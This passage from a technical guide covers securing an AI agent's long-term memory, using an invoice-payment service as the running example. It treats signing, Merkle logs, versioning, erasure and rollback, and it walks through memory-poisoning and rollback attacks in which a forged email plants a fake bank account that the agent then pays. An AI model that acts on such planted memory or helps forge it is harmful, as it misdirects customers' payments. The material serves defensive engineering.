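2. List the hashes of all remaining unsigned records and store the list out of an attacker's reach.
3. Sign the listed records with the migration key.
4. Reject unsigned records.

Signing the old records first would leave newer ones unsigned, because the service writes 86,400 unsigned records a day until the new signing code is running. Rejecting unsigned records too early would make the agent lose its entire memory.

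If the program skips the list and signs each old record when the agent first reads it, an attacker can insert a new unsigned record and wait for the program to sign it. Accepting only unsigned records dated before the migration doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can choose the date.

Most old records need only the label. For example, the agent can still use a note that a customer prefers short replies. For account numbers, the service can look for the original message or ask the customer to confirm the number before the next payment. It then writes a new record with a normal signature. This spreads the work over time, and nobody has to confirm details of suppliers that the customer no longer pays.

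Restoring a backup from before the migration returns unsigned records, and later backups may need keys that the operator has since retired. The operator should therefore keep each public key for at least as long as any backup needs it. The key registry needs a separate restoration procedure, because an old copy may list a stolen key as valid.

### Sharing memory between several hosts

With digital signatures, several servers can share one memory store while each signs with its own private key and holds every server's public key. If the invoice service runs on four servers with equal traffic, the theft of one server's key puts about a quarter of new records in doubt. HMAC doesn't limit the damage this way, because every server would need every secret key.

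Servers need a new public key before they can check the records that depend on it. If they update their key lists once an hour, the operator should publish the key and wait at least an hour before signing records with the matching private key. Otherwise, servers with an old list will reject the new records. The same delay means that servers may accept forged records for up to an hour after the operator withdraws a stolen key, so the operator also needs a way to send urgent withdrawals to every server at once.

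A Merkle log is harder to share between servers. If two servers each add a record at the same moment, both start from the same root, and each calculates a new root that omits the other's record. Whichever root the program accepts, the record missing from it will fail its log check.

Ouyang and Hou anchor the root on a single host and say that replicated memory needs a consensus protocol, which lets the servers agree on one order of entries. They say their implementation section sketches such a protocol, but it doesn't, and they tested only the single-host design.

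The invoice service can avoid the problem by letting one server add all the log entries. One server can easily handle one entry a second, but new records have to wait if it fails. Alternatively, each server can keep its own log, and the program checks a record against the log of the server that wrote it. Writing then continues when one server is down, but the operator has four roots to protect instead of one, and the separate logs don't establish which of two servers wrote first. If one server records account 4471 for Harlow Print and another records a correction a moment later, the program needs a shared version number to determine which record is current.

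## Keeping versions and audit logs, and rolling memory back

A signature or tag covers only one record, so an attacker without any key can still mislead the agent by deleting records or restoring old ones.

### What a valid signature can't reveal

Suppose Harlow Print really changes banks in December. The customer reports the new account, ending 5520, and the program saves it as version 2 of record 88213. Someone who controls the old account and has the database password then deletes version 2 and restores version 1 from a backup. The signature on version 1 is still valid because its text hasn't changed since November, so the agent pays the old account.

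Version numbers, a log and a log root stored elsewhere reveal this together, but each leaves a gap on its own.

| Measure | What it reveals | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed version numbers | A gap, such as versions 1 and 3 without 2 | Delete the newest version |
| Log of all writes and deletions | That version 2 is the newest | Cut the latest entries off the log and restore a database that matches |
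| Log root and length, saved elsewhere | That the log has lost entries | Tamper with entries added since the last save |

The time between saves therefore determines how many writes are unprotected. If the invoice service saves the root once a minute in a separate account, that number is at most 60 at any moment. A root and an entry count take about 40 bytes, so a day of saves takes about 58 kB. The program also has to check that the current log still begins with the entries covered by the last saved root. A Merkle tree allows a short proof of this.

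To detect when a read returns an old version of a record, the program must track which version of each record is newest. It can build an index of the newest versions from the log and keep it in its own memory, where someone with only the database password can't reach it. At 24 bytes per record, the index takes 240 MB for 10 million records.

A deleted record needs a separate check, because a search never returns it. A nightly job can compare the record IDs in the log with those in the database. Until it runs, the agent works without the missing record, which might be an instruction such as "never pay Harlow Print before the due date".

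### Marking records as deleted or outdated

Legitimate deletions have to look different from tampering. MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, never removes entries from its log. To delete a record, it adds a marker with the record's ID and the reason. A record that disappears without a marker is therefore a warning sign.

However, if an attacker restores a deleted record from a backup, its signature is still valid, and because the log keeps the original entry, the program can still prove that the record is in the log. Ouyang and Hou's steps for reading a record don't include checking for a deletion marker, so an implementer has to add that check. It can use the index of newest versions if the index also lists deletions.

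Amazon's AgentCore Memory also keeps old records, marking them as invalid instead of deleting them when new facts replace them. An investigator can then see what the agent's memory used to contain. But if a record's signature doesn't cover the mark, someone with write access could make an outdated record valid again, so the operator should log each change of status.

### Hash chain or Merkle tree

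A log can also take the form of a hash chain, like Rahman and Kim's ledger of completed safety steps. Mostafavi gives this formula for recording an agent's steps:

Root_t = H(Root_{t−1} ‖ H(thought_t ‖ action_t ‖ observation_t)),

where H is a hash function and t numbers the steps. The survey calls the result a "Merkle audit tree", but the formula describes a chain. It does reveal changes to old steps, as long as the latest value is stored safely. An implementer who expects the short proofs of a tree won't get them, though.

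To prove that the oldest of 10 million events belongs to a hash chain, a verifier needs a hash for every later event and has to repeat every hashing step.

| Task | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the oldest of 10 million events | 10 million hashes, 320 MB | 24 hashes, 768 bytes |
| The same, with the chain's value saved elsewhere every day | Up to 86,400 hashes, 2.8 MB | 24 hashes, 768 bytes |

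At that ledger's 1.5 µs per event, the first chain proof takes 15 seconds. With daily saved values, a proof takes 65 ms on average, which is fast enough for an investigator who checks a few records. Proving each of the invoice service's 160 reads a second would keep about ten processor cores busy. A chain is simpler to build than a tree and suits a log that people read from start to end, but a service that checks records on every read needs a tree.

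### When someone asks to be forgotten

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many situations. Suppose the owner of Harlow Print, who trades under her own name, asks the service to forget her account number. An append-only log is meant to keep everything, so the operator needs a way to remove the number without breaking the log.

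**Deleting the text and keeping a hash** works if the log never contained the text. But a plain hash can reveal a short record. Anyone who knows the usual wording of "Harlow Print: pay to account ending 4471" can hash all 10,000 possible endings and find the match in well under a second. The GDPR treats data as personal as long as someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so keeping a hash of a record this easy to guess would be hard to defend.

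In MemLineage, the signed record behind each log entry includes a random 16-byte number, so once the record and its signature are gone, nobody can use the log entry to test a guess about what the record said. The deletion marker should give the reason as a code, because free text such as "customer withdrew account 4471" would put the account number back.

**Destroying an encryption key** also works on records in backups. The program encrypts each record with a separate key and deletes that key on request, which makes every copy of the record unreadable at once. Keys for 10 million records take 320 MB. They need separate backups that are kept only briefly, because if the operator keeps key backups for 30 days, an erased record stays recoverable for that long.

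| | Delete the text, keep a hash | Destroy the key |
|---|---|---|
| Old backups | Still contain the text | Contain only encrypted text |
| Live system | Contains a hash that someone may be able to guess | May still contain encrypted text, the ID and the date |
| Extra work | Finding every copy | Running a key store and encrypting every record |
| Likely mistake | Missing a copy | Keeping an old copy of the key |

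Before building the key store, the operator should settle the legal question of whether destroying a key counts as erasure. The encrypted text still exists after the key is destroyed, and a regulator may ask how the operator knows that no copy of the key survives.

### Erasing what the agent derived

Neither method erases the notes that the agent wrote based on the erased record. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much erased information an attacker can recover from such notes. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a model write the agent's memory. After a request to forget the secrets, a simulated attacker received every file and all current keys. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 secrets. With a separate key for each record, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had included them in other notes.

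A smaller model leaked 22 of 35 secrets in the test with separate keys. It had copied the exact secret in only 14 cases and the topic in 22, so the count of leaked secrets seems to include cases where only the topic leaked.

Ameur and colleagues propose LinEra, in which the key to a derived note depends on the keys to all its sources. It works in three steps:

1. The program computes the key to an original message as F(S, t), where S is a secret that the program stores, t is the message's random tag and F is a keyed function.
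2. It computes the key to a derived note by mixing the keys to all the note's sources with F(S, t) for the note's own tag.
3. To forget a message, it changes S so that nobody can compute F for that message's tag any more. The keys to all notes derived from the message are then lost too, without anyone having to find those notes.

With LinEra, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. Each erasure adds at most 1.3 kB to S, so 100 erasures a day would add at most about 47 MB a year. The program can shrink S again by encrypting all remaining records under a new secret.

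Like lineage with full weights, LinEra counts everything in the prompt as a source, so it also erases notes that merely shared a prompt with the forgotten message. If each message has a probability p of being forgotten and a note depends on f messages, the note survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. For p = 1%, this gives:

| Messages behind each note | Derived notes lost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% |
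| 9 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63% |

Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of notes when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also saw earlier summaries. Lin and colleagues report that the score on questions about the conversations fell from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows and from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries. The model can rewrite the lost notes from the surviving messages, which takes one call per affected window or session.

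Small windows are therefore better where erasure matters, and they also scored higher before anything was forgotten. The invoice service would lose much less to an erasure if its nightly job merged notes supplier by supplier than if it summarised a customer's whole history.

Even with encryption, LinEra doesn't protect a secret that the person repeated in another message, text that left the system earlier, or anything an attacker read with keys stolen before the erasure request. A backup of the old S would also undo the erasure.

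Other copies are easy to overlook. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Embeddings need erasing too, because an attacker can recover much of the original text from them.

An operator can test erasure by planting a harmless secret. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the agent the same questions before the deletion, after it, and again after restoring an older snapshot. The first round matters because a secret the agent never stored would otherwise seem to have been erased. The tester should also look through the remaining files, because a secret that no longer turns up in searches may still be in them.

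### Finding the first bad record

A rollback returns memory to an earlier state after poisoning or a serious mistake. Suppose an employee of the invoice service discovers on Thursday that the agent has paid account 9902. Before changing anything, the operator holds further payments, quarantines the note that led to the payment, and copies the database and the log as evidence.

The operator then finds the earliest record that contains 9902 and traces its recorded sources to the forged email, which arrived on Monday, three days earlier. Other records from the same sender or session are also worth checking, because the attacker may have planted more than one.

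If the wrong answer comes from several vague notes rather than one clear number, a text search may not find them. The operator can instead load an old memory snapshot and ask the agent the same question. With 116 daily snapshots, the operator can find the first bad day in seven tests by halving the range each time. This works only if the agent kept giving the wrong answer from that day on.

### Tracing what came from it

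The invoice service makes 86,400 writes a day, each with eight records in its prompt, which creates 691,200 links a day between records and the notes derived from them. Across 10 million records, that is an average of 0.07 derived notes per record per day, so a forged note that nobody needs will probably have none after three days.

A bad note spreads much faster if the agent uses it often. The agent writes a record in one turn out of 20, so if it reads each bad note 40 times a day, each leads to two more a day. The number of bad notes then triples daily, from 1 to 27 in three days.

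Removing only the original note would leave the other 26. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them restored more but not all of it, even with perfect knowledge of which skills came from which.

### Restoring a snapshot or removing a branch

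The operator can return the whole store to Monday's snapshot or remove only the 27 bad notes. Restoring the snapshot needs no lineage and also undoes changes made directly in the database. But it discards all 259,200 writes from the past three days, about 259,170 of them good. If 1% of the writes contain account numbers, 2,592 of those are lost, and the agent may go back to paying closed accounts.

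| Method | Good writes lost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | About 259,170 | Lineage is missing, or an intruder had access to the database |
| Remove the branch | None, if the links are exact | The source is known and the links are complete |
| Restore the snapshot, then replay the good writes | None, if the operator can identify them | An intruder had access, but a trustworthy history of writes exists |

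Replaying 259,170 stored writes takes about 55 seconds at MemLineage's write speed, because the program saves the existing text again without calling a model. If a bad note replaced or absorbed a good one, a model has to rewrite the good note from the remaining sources. Even if this happened with all 27 notes, it would take only 27 model calls.

In practice, branch removal will delete some good notes. If every record in the prompt counts as a source, the list will include some notes unrelated to account 9902. An employee can review 27 notes, but if the forged note had gone unnoticed for a week, there would be about 2,200 to review, assuming the same growth.

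*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of a user's whole memory at every write and restores one on request. They tested whether an agent then answers as if the later events had never happened. On one set of long conversations, three small models scored 31–39% after a rollback, but only 1–3% when the memory stayed as it was and the prompt told them to ignore later events. Telling a model to disregard the forged note therefore works much less well than removing it.

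ChronoMem also lets a user describe the version to restore in words, such as "go back to before the Paris trip". It chose the right version in 20.5% of cases on one benchmark. On the other, the paper reports 33.4% in a table but 39.4% in the text. An operator should therefore choose the version by its number or by the time in the log.

When ChronoMem rolls back, it deletes all later versions. Su and colleagues haven't built a way to keep two histories side by side or merge them, so the good writes of the past three days wouldn't return on their own. This is another reason to copy the store before rolling back. If only one note is wrong, restoring that record is enough. Su and colleagues report that Google's Vertex AI keeps a history for each memory and can restore a chosen revision.

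Taking a snapshot at every write also needs a lot of storage. If the invoice service has 10,000 customers with 1,000 records each, at 500 bytes per record, one customer's snapshot takes 500 kB, so 86,400 writes a day add 43 GB. Storing only the new text would add 43 MB a day.

A nightly snapshot of the whole store takes 5 GB. With the snapshots and a history of writes, the operator can restore the store to any moment by loading the last snapshot before it and replaying at most a day of writes in about 18 seconds. The history contains the text of the records, so it needs the same encryption keys as the store. It also has to be separate from the append-only log so that records can be erased from it.

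### Putting the agent back to work

An old snapshot can bring back data that someone has since had erased. If Harlow Print's owner had her number deleted on Tuesday, Monday's snapshot still contains it. Lin and colleagues therefore require

restored memory = P_now(memory at the chosen time),

where P_now applies every erasure and every access restriction in force today. Destroyed keys take care of the erasures automatically, provided the operator doesn't restore the old key store along with the records.

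The log must not be rolled back with the memory. If the operator restored Monday's log too, its length would no longer match the root saved elsewhere, and the rollback would look like an attack. Restored records also need new version numbers, because the check for old versions would otherwise reject them. If the bad note was version 2 of record 88213, the program should save the text of version 1 again as version 3. Records that the rollback removes get deletion markers that list the rollback as the reason.

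Copies outside the store can also bring the bad note back. ChronoMem updates its external search index only after it has restored the store, and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds, so the operator should search for 9902 before reopening the service. Sessions that were open during the rollback may still have the number in a summary or a plan, so they need restarting. The program should also clear its cache of verified records.

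Rolling back the memory doesn't recover money, so the operator has to list the payments to account 9902 and contact the banks and customers concerned. The agent can first answer questions from the restored memory, while staff approve its payments for the first few days. Someone should keep searching for the account number over the following weeks. Lin and colleagues describe one repair method that traces the effects of a bad memory and redoes only the affected steps, but some faults came back later.

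### How much to log

The size of the log depends mainly on whether it includes reads. The table assumes 500 bytes per event. An event that covers a whole turn needs another 24 bytes for each of the eight records it lists.

| What the program logs | Events a day | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | 86,400 | 43 MB | 16 GB |
| Turns that propose a payment, with the records used | 17,280 | 12 MB | 4 GB |
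| All turns, with the records used | 1.7 million | 1.2 GB | 436 GB |
| Every read separately | 13.8 million | 6.9 GB | 2.5 TB |

A log of writes shows when the forged note appeared and who wrote it, but not what the agent did with it. The payments to 9902 would turn up in the payment records anyway, but some customers may have asked the agent for Harlow Print's account number and then made the payment themselves. Without a log of reads, an investigator would have to search about 5.2 million conversations from the three days, assuming the service keeps them. With one, the investigator can list the affected turns within minutes and warn those customers.

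The log of reads is also needed to trace which notes were derived from others, unless the program stores each note's sources with it. If someone misuses the agent to look up other people's data, this log may be the only evidence, because reading doesn't change the store.

One event per turn lists the same records as eight separate events and takes about a sixth of the space, so the invoice service has little reason to log each read separately. The events should list record IDs and versions but not the records' text. Erasure requests then don't require changes to the log, and an attacker can't steal account numbers from it.

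How long the operator keeps logs matters as much as how large they are, because a planted note can go unused for weeks and take even longer to discover. If the operator deletes the log of reads after 30 days, a note that the agent first used 40 days ago will seem to have caused less harm than it did. The service has been storing records for 116 days, and keeping turn-level events for that whole period takes 139 GB.

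The delay should be small, but neither design has a published measurement for a complete audit log. Ouyang and Hou's 3.7 µs is only the time taken to add an entry to the tree, and Su and colleagues measured accuracy but not storage or speed. ChronoMem also handles one write at a time for each user and uses a database that allows only one writer, and its developers haven't tested it with many simultaneous users. Operators should therefore include logging and snapshots in their load tests.

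Saving the event safely to disk will probably be the slowest step, but the program doesn't always have to wait for it. It should save the event for a payment before making the payment, so that a crash can't leave a payment unrecorded. It can save events for ordinary answers in batches once a second, though a crash would then lose the record of about 20 turns.
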